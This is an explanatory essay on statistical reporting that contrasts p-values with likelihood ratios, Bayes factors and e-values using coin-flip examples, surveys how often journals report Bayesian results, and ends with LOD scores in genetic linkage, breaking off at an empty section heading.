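# Why scientific papers rarely report results as Bayesian updates, and what that means for combining evidence

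## What a quantitative update is, and how seldom papers report one

Bayesian updating means revising the probability of a hypothesis in light of new evidence. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, determines how much the probability rises or falls. Few scientific papers present their results in this form. A typical paper in medicine, psychology or ecology states a hypothesis, describes an experiment or a set of observations, and reports a p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if the effect under study did not exist. If the p-value falls below a conventional threshold, usually 0.05, the authors call the result statistically significant. They seldom state how much more probable the hypothesis has become.

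A reader with only one paper can manage with a report of whether its result was significant. A reader with ten papers on the same question, some with significant results and some without, needs a way to combine the evidence, and a list of which results were significant doesn't provide one. Statisticians disagree about what papers should report to make this possible. Some want likelihoods, others want Bayes factors or posterior probabilities, and many think an estimate with its standard error is already enough. Six coin flips can illustrate each of these options.

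### Bayes' rule on six flips

Suppose six flips of a coin give HHHHHT. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair, another that it lands heads five times in six. A fair coin produces this exact sequence with probability (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%, and the biased coin with probability (5/6)⁵ × 1/6, or about 6.7%. These figures are likelihoods, the probabilities each hypothesis gives to the observed data. Both are low because any particular sequence of six flips is improbable, and neither means much by itself. The likelihood ratio, which is one divided by the other, measures how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over the other. Here it is 4.3 in favour of the biased coin.

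Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are another way of writing a probability. Odds of 1 to 1 mean 50%, and odds of 1 to 99 mean 1%. The prior odds are those a reader gives the hypothesis before seeing the data, and the posterior odds are those the reader gives it afterward. Take a reader who found the coin in a magician's pocket and thinks it is as likely to be the biased kind as the fair kind. Her prior odds are 1 to 1 and her posterior odds are 4.3 to 1, so her probability for the biased coin rises from 50% to 81%. A second reader got the coin as change in a shop and gives the biased hypothesis a probability of 1%. His prior odds are 1 to 99 and his posterior odds are 4.3 to 99, which is a probability of about 4%. The two still disagree widely, but the flips multiplied both readers' odds by 4.3. That factor comes from the experiment,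 while the prior odds come from the reader.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithm of 4.3 is 0.63, so the six flips add 0.63 to anyone's log odds, and a second run with the same outcome adds another 0.63. The total corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 18.4, which brings the first reader to 95% and the second to 16%. This works only for independent evidence. If the experimenter made twenty runs and published only the two most striking, the sum would be wrong, and no formula applied to those two runs could correct it.

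The p-value for the same flips comes from a different calculation, which takes the fair coin as the null hypothesis and adds up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as extreme as the one observed. If "extreme" means many heads, these are the six sequences with five heads and the one with six, so the p-value is 7/64, or 0.11, which is not significant by the usual convention. This calculation uses neither the coin that lands heads five times in six nor anybody's prior, so 0.11 cannot be the probability that the coin is fair. For the two readers above, that probability is 19% and 96%.

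### What a paper could report

A paper about this coin could commit its authors to very little or to a great deal. The most cautious paper would contain only the raw sequence of flips. Readers could then examine any hypothesis, including ones the authors never thought of, such as that the flips depend on one another. But in a real study, readers would have to build a statistical model, learn how the instruments behaved and find out which observations the authors excluded. In medicine, privacy rules often prevent readers from getting the data at all.

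An estimate with its standard error, the typical size of its sampling error, is far more compact. For HHHHHT, the estimated chance of heads is 0.83 and the standard error is 0.15. Readers can average such estimates across studies, giving more weight to the precise ones, which is the basic operation of meta-analysis. They can also draw a bell curve around the estimate and read approximate likelihoods off it. For 330 heads in 600 flips, the bell curve gives a likelihood ratio of 20.7 for a 55% coin against a fair one, close to the exact ratio of 20.2. For HHHHHT, it gives a ratio of 11 for an 83% coin against a fair one, but the exact ratio is 4.3. The view that estimates and standard errors suffice is therefore well supported for large samples and hypotheses not too far from the estimate, but less so for small or lopsided data.

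The likelihood function removes the approximation. It gives the likelihood of the same data for every value of the unknown quantity. If h is the chance of heads, the function is h⁵(1 − h). A reader can set h to 2/3 and find that the data favor that coin over a fair one by 2.8 to 1. To combine independent studies of the same quantity, the reader multiplies their functions. Some reformers want the likelihood function to replace the p-value. But the function doesn't cover hypotheses outside the chosen model, so it can't be used for the dependent flips either, and with many unknowns it becomes too large to print.

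Most scientific hypotheses are vaguer than "the coin lands heads five times in six". "The coin is biased" is a composite hypothesis, meaning that it allows a range of values. It gives no definite probability to HHHHHT until someone decides how to weight the possible biases. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio that averages each composite hypothesis over a prior on its possible values. If every chance of heads from 0 to 1 gets equal weight, the Bayes factor for "biased" against "fair" is 1.5. If the equal weighting covers only chances above one half, it is 2.9. The highest it can be is 4.3, which requires putting all the weight on five in six, the chance that fits these flips best. Readers who accept the weights can multiply their prior odds by the Bayes factor, but those who don't will need the likelihood function or the data to calculate a different one.

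A posterior commits to more than any other kind of report, because it includes the paper's prior. "The coin is biased with probability 81%" answers the question that most readers have. If the paper states its prior, readers can divide it out and put in their own. If they combine papers without doing this, they count the prior more than once. Suppose two papers each start from odds of 1 to 99 that the coin is biased, and each reports a separate run of HHHHHT. Multiplying their posterior odds gives about 1 to 530, but counting the prior only once gives the correct figure, about 1 to 5.

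P-values fit badly into this scheme. Multiplying odds by a p-value does not update them correctly, and multiplying two p-values together does not give a valid combined p-value. The table shows what happens when two runs both give HHHHHT.

| Quantity | One run | Both runs analysed together | The two separate figures multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, five in six against fair | 4.3 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
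| Bayes factor, any bias equally likely, against fair | 1.5 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| P-value, at least this many heads | 0.11 | 0.019 | 0.012 |

Only the values in the first row can safely be multiplied. Multiplying the Bayes factors fails because the second run should start from what the first run showed about the size of the bias, and a second paper that starts again from equal weights discards that information. Multiplying p-values has a more basic problem. A p-value is never larger than 1, so including another study can never make the evidence look weaker. Ten studies with p = 0.5, a typical result when there is no effect, multiply to about 0.001.

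Statisticians have valid rules for combining p-values. In *E-values as statistical evidence*, Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) compare several measures of evidence on 21 criteria. They accept that p-values accumulate across a fixed number of independent experiments, but not when the decision to run the next experiment depended on the last result, which is surely more common in research. They propose the e-value instead, a non-negative statistic whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. E-values from successive studies can be multiplied even when early results prompted the later studies. However, a large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis but not necessarily for any particular alternative, so in general it cannot replace the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule.

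A given p-value also doesn't represent a fixed amount of evidence. For a test of one quantity, a common approximation gives the Bayes factor in favour of the null hypothesis as √n × exp(−z²/2), where n is the number of observations and z is the distance of the estimate from the null value in standard errors. At p = 0.05, z is 1.96. The Bayes factor then favours an effect by about 2 to 1 with 10 observations, but favours the null hypothesis by about 15 to 1 with 10,000. *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (2026) gives a conversion of this kind, which needs more than the p-value but uses only statistics that papers routinely print.

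### How often Bayesian results appear in print

Cristea and Ioannidis (2018), in *P values in display items are ubiquitous and almost invariably significant*, checked by hand the figures and tables of research articles that *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* published in January 1997 and January 2017. Ten of 390 articles used Bayesian methods, and three, under 1%, did so without any p-values. These pooled figures slightly understate recent use, because all ten articles date from 2017. They made up nearly 6% of the 178 articles included for that year, and the three without p-values made up just under 2%. The survey would also have missed a Bayesian analysis that appeared only in the running text. P-values nevertheless spread much faster in absolute terms. Between the two years, their number in figures and tables grew 2.5-fold in *Nature* and 14.5-fold in *PNAS*.

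In 2015 a large project failed to reproduce many published psychology experiments, which gave the field more reason than most to reconsider its statistics. Böschen (2023), in *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021*, ran text-mining software over 57,909 articles from 12 journals. The share that mentioned Bayesian inference rose from 1% in 2010 to 4% in 2021. Since the average for the years after 2015 was about 5%, growth seems to have stalled before the end of the period. The share also varied widely between journals. In 2021 it was 17% in *Psychology and Aging* and 1% in the *Journal of Family Psychology*. The *Journal of Management* reached 26% in 2015, the year of its special issue on Bayesian methods. The use of confidence intervals grew more, from 21% of articles up to 2015 to 32% afterwards. This may have been the more useful change for a reader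 who wants to combine studies, because a confidence interval contains much the same information as an estimate with its standard error.

In *p-Values Are Not Evidence*, Arno, Blackmore and colleagues (2026) read 130 articles in ecology and environmental science, drawn from one issue each of five journals in 1999, 2009 and 2019. They found 806 instances of frequentist inference (the family of methods that includes the p-value) and ten of Bayesian inference. Six of the ten Bayesian instances came from 1999, but a single paper can contribute many instances, so ten is too few to establish a decline. Only one paper reported a likelihood ratio as a measure of evidence, and six others used likelihoods to choose among models.

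Bayesian results are even rarer in medical abstracts. Chavalarias, Wallach and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of Reporting P Values in the Biomedical Literature, 1990-2015*, examined by hand 796 abstracts of articles with empirical data and found no Bayes factors. None of the 99 full texts they read used Bayesian methods. Their findings also weaken the argument that estimates with standard errors already suffice, because many papers omitted these. Only 1.8% of the abstracts contained both an effect size and a confidence interval, and four of the full texts gave confidence intervals for all the effect sizes they reported.

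Effect sizes have become more common in abstracts, at least in reproductive medicine. Feng, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical significance and publication reporting bias in abstracts of reproductive medicine studies*, searched 24,907 abstracts from 1990 to 2022. The share reporting an effect size, with or without a p-value, rose from about 5% in 1990 to about 40% in 2021. Only 19 abstracts, fewer than one in a thousand, contained Bayes factors or related statistics, though some papers may report a Bayes factor in the body and omit it from the abstract.

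More recent work gives little sign that papers are moving away from significance testing. Emmert-Streib (2024), in *Trends in null hypothesis significance testing*, counted articles in the Web of Science database that used the vocabulary of significance testing. Their share of all articles rose more than twice as steeply from 2017 to 2022 as from 2010 to 2015, although the American Statistical Association warned about p-values in 2016. The share that mentioned confidence intervals or Bayes factors did not grow significantly in the later period. The counts are based on vocabulary, so an article attacking p-values counts the same as one relying on them, but there cannot be enough attacks to explain the rise. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, reviewed a decade of reform proposals and concluded that practice had changed little. They cite a preprint with data up to 2025,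 which found that in every year since 1998, between 94% and 98% of biomedical papers with p-values included at least one of 0.05 or lower.

*bayesics* (2026), which introduces a statistical software package of that name, tracks the phrase "credible interval", the Bayesian counterpart of the confidence interval, in articles in the Europe PMC database. Use of the phrase has climbed steeply since about 2003, but "confidence interval" remains far more common. In empirical software engineering, Bayesian papers are so rare that a participant in the focus group *All About That Bayes* (2026) said "you can typically easily guess who the authors are". A participant also recalled that reviewers responded very positively to about 80% of such submissions. People who already use a method and choose to discuss it are hardly a random sample, but the remark suggests that habit and training explain the scarcity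 more than rejection does.

All of these figures probably overstate how often papers report an update, because a paper can use a Bayesian method without stating how much the data raised or lowered the odds of its hypothesis. *Use of Bayesian approaches in oncology clinical trials* identified 640 Bayesian trials among 84,850 cancer trials from 2004 to October 2024, or 0.75%. In early cancer trials, the Bayesian part is often a rule for choosing the next patient's dose, and the final report may contain no probability for any hypothesis about the drug. A psychologist may likewise fit a Bayesian model because it handles repeated measurements well, print a credible interval, and then check whether the interval excludes zero, which is effectively a significance test. None of the surveys counted papers with a sentence of the form "these data multiply the odds of our hypothesis by four". The surveys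 can also miss some updates, because a search for "Bayes" does not find geneticists who report log odds without using the word.

Papers often contain the information needed to calculate an update even when they don't report one. Arno and colleagues had enough information to calculate a likelihood ratio for 855 of the 1,084 test results they collected. The calculations took judgement, though, and readers could easily get different answers. For one term in an experiment on sea stars, Arno and colleagues got a ratio of 1.8 by one method and 9.5 by another.

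Their interpretation of such ratios is also questionable. In a salmon experiment with a p-value of 0.38, they take a likelihood ratio of 24.8 as strong evidence for an interaction between the fish's parentage and the site. But this ratio compares the best-fitting version of a more complicated model with a simpler one, and extra parameters improve the fit even when they capture only noise. The p-value of 0.38 means that chance alone would produce a ratio at least this large in 38% of such experiments. A reader could multiply her odds by the coin's 4.3, which compared two hypotheses with definite values, but not by the 24.8. Chugg and colleagues class such maximised ratios among the measures that do not accumulate from one study to the next.

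## The proposal to report likelihood functions instead of p-values

If papers reported likelihoods, readers would not have to reconstruct likelihood ratios from other statistics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argues for this in *Likelihood functions, p-values, and the replication crisis*. It is a dialogue between a Bayesian, a scientist and a confused undergraduate, and its running example is the coin-flip sequence HHHHHT. It appeared on Arbital, a website of mathematical explanations, alongside a shorter page, *Report likelihoods, not p-values*, which Arbital credits to his colleague Nate Soares.

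Yudkowsky wants authors to publish their raw data with some likelihood functions calculated from them, but "not posteriors, never posteriors," as his Bayesian puts it. A posterior should take account of all the relevant evidence, and an experimenter can't be sure of having it all. Another laboratory may have published a result she hasn't read, or may publish one next week. That result would make her posterior out of date, but it wouldn't change her own data or their likelihood function. Anyone who wants a posterior can choose a prior and multiply it by the likelihood functions from the papers they collect.

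Yudkowsky expects five benefits. Likelihoods don't divide results into positive and negative. An experimenter whose ten flips give HHTHTTTHHH has found evidence of 3.8 to 1 for a fair coin over one that lands heads five times in six, rather than "failed" to find a bias. Authors would have more reason to publish raw data, since a likelihood depends on the exact observations. Readers would notice when two studies disagree about the size of an effect, instead of counting both as significant. They could combine studies by multiplying the likelihoods. And authors could no longer manipulate their statistics without lying about the data or omitting some of it.

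Reporting a result only as "not significant" can leave out much of what the data show. Cahusac (2023), in *Log Likelihood Ratios for Common Statistical Tests Using the likelihoodR Package*, reanalyses a classic data set on the extra hours that ten patients slept on a drug, which William Gosset used when he introduced the t-test. The average gain was 0.75 hours, with a p-value of 0.22. The data favour a gain of 0.9 hours over no gain by only 2.4 to 1, but over a gain of two hours by 8.4 to 1. They do little to settle whether the drug works, but they are fair evidence against a large effect. The 95% confidence interval, about −0.5 to 2.0 hours, gives much the same information.

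Yudkowsky overstates the point about effect sizes. He writes that if one experiment finds a significant effect of 0.4 and another a significant effect of 0.1, the finding has not replicated. Whether it has depends on how precise the two estimates are. With standard errors of 0.19 and 0.04, both results are significant, but if both experiments were measuring the same effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The combined likelihood function peaks at 0.11. Readers can work this out from either the likelihood functions or the effect sizes and their standard errors.

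Multiplying likelihood functions works when the studies measure the same quantity. Lakens, in his textbook chapter *Likelihoods*, multiplies the curve for 8 heads in 10 flips by the curve for 4 heads in 10, and gets the curve for 12 in 20. If the two experimenters had instead seen 80 and 40 heads in 100 flips each, the product would peak at 0.6, a value that neither experiment supports. A careful reader could catch this, because the results are 31 million times more probable if the coins have separate chances of 0.8 and 0.4 than if they share a chance of 0.6. But a reader who only multiplies the curves and rescales the product would see a narrow peak, with no sign that the experiments conflict.

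Lakens also calculates how much evidence mixed results can provide for a real effect. Suppose six studies each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Three significant and three nonsignificant results are then 38 times as likely if the effect is real as if there is no effect, provided the researchers published all six studies.

### Earlier versions of the idea

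The geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, in *Likelihood* (1972), and the biostatistician Richard Royall, in *Statistical Evidence* (1997), argued that the likelihood ratio is the proper measure of evidence. Royall treated a ratio of 8 as moderately strong evidence and 32 as strong. He thought that likelihoods were enough to establish what the data show, but not to decide what to believe or do.

Members of this school call themselves likelihoodists, and they are not Bayesians. Most of them want no priors in science, whereas Yudkowsky wants readers to have priors but authors to leave theirs out of their papers. Likelihoodists have always had trouble making themselves understood. Cahusac quotes Edwards's story of a conference where Edwards spent 45 minutes explaining the advantages of likelihood inference. The chairman then thanked him for lecturing on a different subject, the method of maximum likelihood,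 which is a standard technique for estimating a quantity.

Some Bayesians reached similar advice by thinking about their readers. The economist Clifford Hildreth, in *Bayesian Statisticians and Remote Clients* (1963), asked what statisticians should report to people whose priors they don't know. The likelihood function is a natural answer. James Dickey, in *Scientific Reporting and Personal Probabilities* (1973), wanted reports to show how the posterior varies with the prior. For HHHHHT, such a report might include a table showing that a prior of 10% for the five-in-six coin becomes 32%, 25% becomes 59%, and 75% becomes 93%. The table would spare readers the arithmetic, and Yudkowsky's argument against posteriors hardly applies to it, since its author doesn't claim to have gathered all the evidence.

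### Stopping rules

Yudkowsky's boldest claim is that nobody can manipulate a likelihood function by honest reporting. His main argument is about the decision to stop collecting data.

Suppose an experimenter planned to flip the coin six times and got HHHHHT. Of the 64 possible sequences, 7 have at least five heads, so the one-sided p-value is 7/64, or 0.11. (The two-sided p-value is 0.22.) Now suppose she planned to keep flipping until the first tail and got the same sequence. A result at least as extreme would take six or more flips, which happens only if the first five are all heads, so the one-sided p-value is 1/32, or 0.03. The same six flips are significant at the 0.05 level under the second plan but not under the first.

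The likelihood function is the same under both plans. A coin with chance h of heads produces HHHHHT with probability h⁵(1 − h), whichever plan the experimenter followed. If she reports only that one of the six flips was a tail, the probability is six times as high, because the tail could have come anywhere, but the six cancels out of the ratio of likelihoods for any two values of h.

*Eliezer's example on Bayesian statistics is wr… oops!*, a forum post, began as an attempt to refute this. Its author reasoned that someone who stops at the first tail will rarely reach a sixth flip with a fair coin, so the plan must affect what the flips mean. After doing the algebra, the author found that the observed result has the same probability under both plans, although results that did not occur have very different probabilities.

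The coin-flipping example is artificial, but milder forms of the problem are common. *The next steps* quotes the statistician Jerome Cornfield on an experimenter who narrowly misses p = 0.05 and asks how many more observations he needs. Strictly speaking, no number of further observations can give him a valid test at the 5% level. He would have published if the first batch had reached that level, so his first look already carried a 5% risk of a false positive, and a second look can only add to it.

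Testing many times as data come in makes a false positive much more likely. Colling and Szűcs (2018), in *Statistical reform and the replication crisis*, simulated a researcher who tests after every observation from the tenth to the thousandth and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. Although there was no real effect, about 46% of the 10,000 runs reached significance, half of them within 56 observations.

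### How often the truth can look bad

The same researcher would do much worse if she had to produce a high likelihood ratio. Suppose she compares the true hypothesis with one rival, which she fixed in advance, and stops as soon as the data favour the rival by k to 1. Consider all the sequences of data that would make her stop. Each has a likelihood ratio of at least k, so the true hypothesis gives it at most 1/k of the probability that the rival gives it. Adding up over all these sequences:

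P(she ever stops, if the true hypothesis holds) ≤ (1/k) × P(she ever stops, if the rival holds) ≤ 1/k

The last step holds because no probability exceeds 1. So a ratio of 20 to 1 against the truth turns up at most 5% of the time, even if she can keep sampling forever. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) gives the general form of this result, Ville's inequality.

Yudkowsky describes a simulation of the same situation. The program flipped a fair coin up to 300 times and after each flip calculated the likelihood ratio between a coin that lands heads 55% of the time and a fair coin. The ratio reached 20 to 1 in favour of the biased coin in 1.4% of runs. This is well below 5% because 300 flips are often too few to tell such similar coins apart. A coin that did land heads 55% of the time would reach 20 to 1 within 300 flips only a little more than a quarter of the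 time, and a fair coin does so about a twentieth as often, which is about 1.4%. Without the limit on flips, the fair coin's figure would rise to nearly 5%.

The bound leaves some room for manipulation. A commenter on the forum post imagines a casino where every bet is fair and a regulator who approves any drug whose maker turns one dollar into ten. The maker cannot expect to make money, but it can choose its bets so that it succeeds 10% of the time. Similarly, a company can design a trial to reach a required likelihood ratio as often as the bound allows. This is a concern if the regulator uses a fixed threshold. It matters less to a reader who multiplies her odds by whatever ratio the trial produces, because the designs that occasionally produce a high ratio for a useless drug will usually produce evidence against it.

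### Hypotheses and analyses chosen after seeing the data

The proof fails if the rival depends on the data. If a fair coin lands heads five times in a row, a two-headed coin chosen afterwards as the rival beats it by 32 to 1. If all five flips are tails, a two-tailed coin does equally well. One or the other happens in 1 case out of 16, or 6.25%, which exceeds the 5% limit for ratios of at least 20 to 1. An experimenter who keeps flipping, and always compares the fair coin with whatever bias fits best so far, is certain to reach 20 to 1 eventually, or any other ratio. She can get there faster by adding parameters. In a large sample, a model with ten superfluous parameters fitted to the data beats the true, simpler model by 20 to 1 or more about 82% of the time.

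After 20 flips of a fair coin, the hypothesis that someone rigged the coin to give exactly that sequence has a likelihood about a million times higher than the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Yudkowsky, who discusses this extreme case, argues that such a specific hypothesis deserves a prior at least a million times smaller, unless somebody wrote it down before the flips. That is sound advice, but readers then have to spot which of the printed ratios need such a discount.

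Printing the whole likelihood function protects readers better than printing a ratio, because the author doesn't choose the rival hypothesis. A reader who initially gives equal weight to every possible chance of heads will average the function over all of them. For her, five heads in a row count 5.3 to 1 against the fair coin instead of 32 to 1. The 1/k bound applies to averages like hers as long as the weights don't depend on the data.

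A likelihood function still depends on the author's choice of data and model. Colling and Szűcs quote the psychologist Daryl Bem's advice on data analysis: "Analyze the sexes separately. Make up new composite indices." Ten independent tests at the 5% level give about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Colling and Szűcs also cite a survey of 819 psychology papers in which only about 1% of researchers accounted for the many tests within a standard analysis of several factors.

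Selective reporting can also distort likelihood ratios. If an author calculates ratios for 20 independent subgroups with no real effect and reports only the largest, the chance that it exceeds 20 to 1 can be as high as 64%. Yudkowsky makes an exception for authors who omit data, and one commenter on the forum post defends him by counting omission as lying. But researchers who drop an unpromising subgroup seldom think of it as lying, and publication bias can arise even when every author is honest.

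### The error-statistical objection

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks these problems show that likelihoods are the wrong measure of evidence. In her account, data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. To judge severity, a reader has to know what else the procedure could have produced, so the stopping rule matters, as do the number of subgroups the author tried and when the author thought of the hypothesis. A likelihood ratio contains none of this information. Colling and Szűcs make the related point that p-values justify an inference only because a sound procedure seldom yields small ones when there is no effect.

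Likelihoodists reply that Mayo confuses the reliability of a procedure with the strength of a particular result. Royall agreed that researchers should work out in advance how often a study will yield weak or misleading evidence. Cahusac's software calculates that a study needs 38 pairs of measurements to have an 80% chance of a likelihood ratio of at least 7.4 in the right direction for a medium-sized effect, compared with 34 for a conventional test with 80% power. But once the results are in, likelihoodists see no reason to consider results that never occurred. If two experimenters record HHHHHT from the same coin, they argue, it would be odd for one to have better evidence because the other had privately intended to keep flipping. They accept that the flips support the rigged coin over the fair coin, but add that this support doesn't by itself make the rigged coin believable. In an example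 from Lakens, 50 heads in 100 flips favour a 30% chance of heads over an 80% chance by about 800,000 to 1, though a fair coin explains the data far better than either.

For two hypotheses fixed in advance, the likelihoodists have the better argument, since the 1/k bound limits errors under any stopping rule. Mayo's objection is much stronger when the author found the hypothesis by searching the data. A reader with a considered prior for every possible subgroup and outcome could in principle ignore how the author searched, but nobody has such priors, so a count of the comparisons the author tried is a useful substitute. Papers would therefore have to report that count even if they gave up p-values.

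### E-values as betting scores

The e-value is an attempt to keep the multiplication while also controlling error rates. For example, a gambler might start with $1 and bet on each flip of a coin at odds that would be fair if the coin were fair. Each time, she puts five-sixths of her money on heads and one-sixth on tails, so a head multiplies her money by 5/3 and a tail by 1/3. After HHHHHT she has $4.29, which equals the likelihood ratio for the five-in-six coin. If the coin is fair, no betting scheme makes money on average, and her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The statistician Glenn Shafer calls her final sum a betting score.

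She may also change her bets as she learns, provided she places each one before the flip. Suppose she always stakes the fraction (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2) of her money on heads and the rest on tails. HHHHHT then leaves her with $1.52, the same as the Bayes factor for a hypothesis that gives every possible bias of the coin equal weight. She did not have to name a rival hypothesis in advance and could not pick one afterwards, but she forgoes some money while she learns.

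E-values are also less sensitive than ordinary tests. An estimate reaches p = 0.05 when it lies 1.96 standard errors from the null value. An e-value of 20 requires an estimate at least 2.45 standard errors away, even if the gambler guessed the size of the effect perfectly.

How to combine e-values depends on whether they are independent. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* gives an example in which two laboratories obtain e-values of 7.3 and 8.7 for the same null hypothesis. If the laboratories worked independently, the combined e-value is the product, about 64. If they shared subjects or data, the average, 8.0, is valid but the product is not. Averaging also corrects for testing many subgroups. If one subgroup has an e-value of 20 and nineteen have e-values of zero, the average is 1, which is no evidence against the null hypothesis.

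This flexibility suits meta-analysis. ter Schure and Grünwald (2021), in *ALL-IN meta-analysis*, propose a meta-analysis that researchers can update after every new observation, without fixing the number of trials, the number of patients or the analysis dates in advance. They would also let the evidence so far guide decisions to start, stop or expand individual trials. ter Schure and Amstutz (2026), in *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis*, present the method in a Cochrane journal on evidence synthesis, both for reviews planned ahead and for reviews of finished trials.

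The product of e-values from separate studies can be valid but easy to misread. *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* (2026) combines two independent studies from different countries on whether screen use is associated with depression. A multiverse analysis also addresses selective choices, by running many defensible versions of an analysis. For television, one study gave an e-value of 126,827 and the other 0.798, so the product is about 101,000. That is very strong evidence against the hypothesis that television has no association with depression in either study, but practically all of it comes from one study. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) warns that multiplication is no "automatic license for pooling", since trials with different patients or outcomes rarely test an identical null hypothesis. An e-value also doesn't estimate the size of the effect, so a meta-analyst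 would still want the effect estimates and standard errors.

### Getting a likelihood function out of a regression

In 2024, a student raised the more practical objection that researchers do not know how to produce a likelihood function for an ordinary regression, the method behind a large share of published results. The likelihood function for coin flips is obvious, but a regression has a coefficient for every predictor and an unknown amount of noise.

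For a single coefficient, the numbers in a standard regression table are enough. Let b be the estimated coefficient, s its standard error, n the number of observations and ν the number of observations minus the number of fitted coefficients. If the errors follow a bell curve, the likelihood of any proposed value β is proportional to

[1 + (b − β)² / (νs²)]^(−n/2)

For a coefficient of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.15, estimated from 50 observations in a model with four coefficients, the formula gives a ratio of 14 to 1 for a true value of 0.2 over a true value of zero. The simple bell curve around the estimate gives almost the same answer. Both formulas remove the nuisance parameters, here the other coefficients and the amount of noise, by setting them to whatever values fit best for each β. The result is called a profile likelihood, and the 1/k bound holds for it only approximately. It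 also doesn't help a reader who has a prior about several coefficients at once.

An article in The Conversation goes further and argues that a p-value and the sample size already identify one likelihood function. This is true of a simple test with a sample size fixed in advance, but not of the coin flips HHHHHT, which give a p-value of 0.11 or 0.03 depending on the stopping rule, even though the likelihood function is the same.

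Few researchers will work through such formulas by hand, and Cahusac found that none of the major commercial statistics packages, such as SPSS, SAS and Minitab, reports likelihood ratios. He describes a vicious circle in which the lack of software keeps the method out of papers, so it isn't taught, so even fewer papers use it. His own free package, likelihoodR, covers 14 kinds of analysis and draws the likelihood function for many of them. Some of it is available in jamovi, a program that researchers can use without writing code. The package reports the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that readers can add up the results of independent studies. But its linear regression accepts only one predictor, and its logistic regression, for yes-or-no outcomes, accepts at most six. These limits exclude many of the regressions that social scientists and epidemiologists publish, although the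 formula above would cover the linear ones.

The statistician Andrew Gelman raises a problem that better software would not solve. In *Alan Sokal's comments on "Abandon Statistical Significance"* (2017), he responds to the physicist Alan Sokal, who had brought up the likelihood function in a discussion of significance testing. Gelman does not object to it, but notes that it summarises the data under a particular model, and that much applied work has no clear model. He prefers to ask researchers to display all the comparisons of interest, not just the significant ones. His point supports Yudkowsky's other demand, for the raw data. It is not a reason to prefer p-values, because a p-value from a regression depends on the same model as the likelihood function.

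## Gene mapping, where papers have reported log odds since 1955

Genetic linkage, the study of which genes are inherited together, has a clear model in Mendel's laws, so Gelman's complaint that much applied work lacks one does not apply. Geneticists have published likelihood ratios in a standard form since the 1950s. In *Likelihood and Linkage*, Thompson (1996) calls genetic epidemiology "almost unique among the sciences" because its researchers accept the likelihood function as the normal basis for inference.

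### Linkage and the LOD score

A person carries two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and passes a single copy to each child. That copy is usually a mix of the two, because they swap segments when an egg or sperm forms. Genes on different chromosomes are inherited independently. Genes close together on one chromosome are usually inherited together, because a swap seldom falls between them, and geneticists call them linked. A child who gets one gene of a pair from the parent's mother and the other from the parent's father is called a recombinant, and the probability of this is the recombination fraction. It is close to zero for neighbouring genes and one half for unlinked ones.

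Linkage helps researchers find a disease gene they have never seen. They choose a marker, such as a blood group or a variable stretch of DNA, and check whether the disease and the marker travel together through a family. The LOD score compares the likelihood of the family's data at a given recombination fraction θ with their likelihood if the two are unlinked:

LOD(θ) = log₁₀ [likelihood at θ / likelihood at ½]

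Suppose researchers can tell whether each of a family's ten children is a recombinant, and one is. At a recombination fraction of 0.1 the likelihood is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, and at one half it is 0.5¹⁰. The ratio is about 40, and its base-10 logarithm, the LOD score, is 1.6. A second family with the same result adds another 1.6, which brings the sum to 3.2 and the likelihood ratio to nearly 1,600. The score is the amount that the data add to a reader's log odds, even though "LOD" stands for "logarithm of the odds".

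Geneticists often print the score at several recombination fractions, which gives readers a rough likelihood function. They need it when families disagree. In this table, the other family has four recombinants among ten births. (The sums use unrounded scores.)

| Recombination fraction | One recombinant in ten | Four recombinants in ten | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.51 | −2.33 | −0.82 |
| 0.1 | 1.60 | −1.26 | 0.33 |
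| 0.2 | 1.44 | −0.37 | 1.07 |
| 0.3 | 1.09 | −0.01 | 1.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.70 |

If two papers had printed only the highest score for each family, a reader would have added 1.60 and 0.09 and got 1.69. That total is too high because the two scores occur at different recombination fractions. When both families are scored at the same fraction, the sum is at most 1.14, at a fraction of 0.25.

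A table like this also makes a negative result useful. *Candidate high myopia loci on chromosomes 18p and 12q do not play a major role in susceptibility to common myopia* (2004) gives scores for 40 Amish families at seven recombination fractions. For one marker on chromosome 12, the score at 0.1 is −6.27, so under the assumed model the data count nearly two million to one against a gene at that distance. At 0.4 the score is −0.31, which is only two to one against under the same model.

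Data from real families are rarely as complete as they are for these ten births. Without the grandparents' genes, researchers may see that nine children fall into one group and one into the other, but not know whether that means one recombinant or nine. Averaging over the two possibilities halves the likelihood ratio and lowers the score from 1.6 to 1.3. The calculation gets much harder with several generations and missing relatives. *LOD Score Linkage Analysis*, a set of course notes, reproduces a 1956 formula with dozens of terms for one large family with elliptocytosis, an inherited disorder of the red blood cells. The original paper reported a peak score of 3.31, but the formula as printed in the notes peaks at 2.84, and a later computer program gives 3.40. The family tree is in print, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

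### Adding families until the evidence is strong enough

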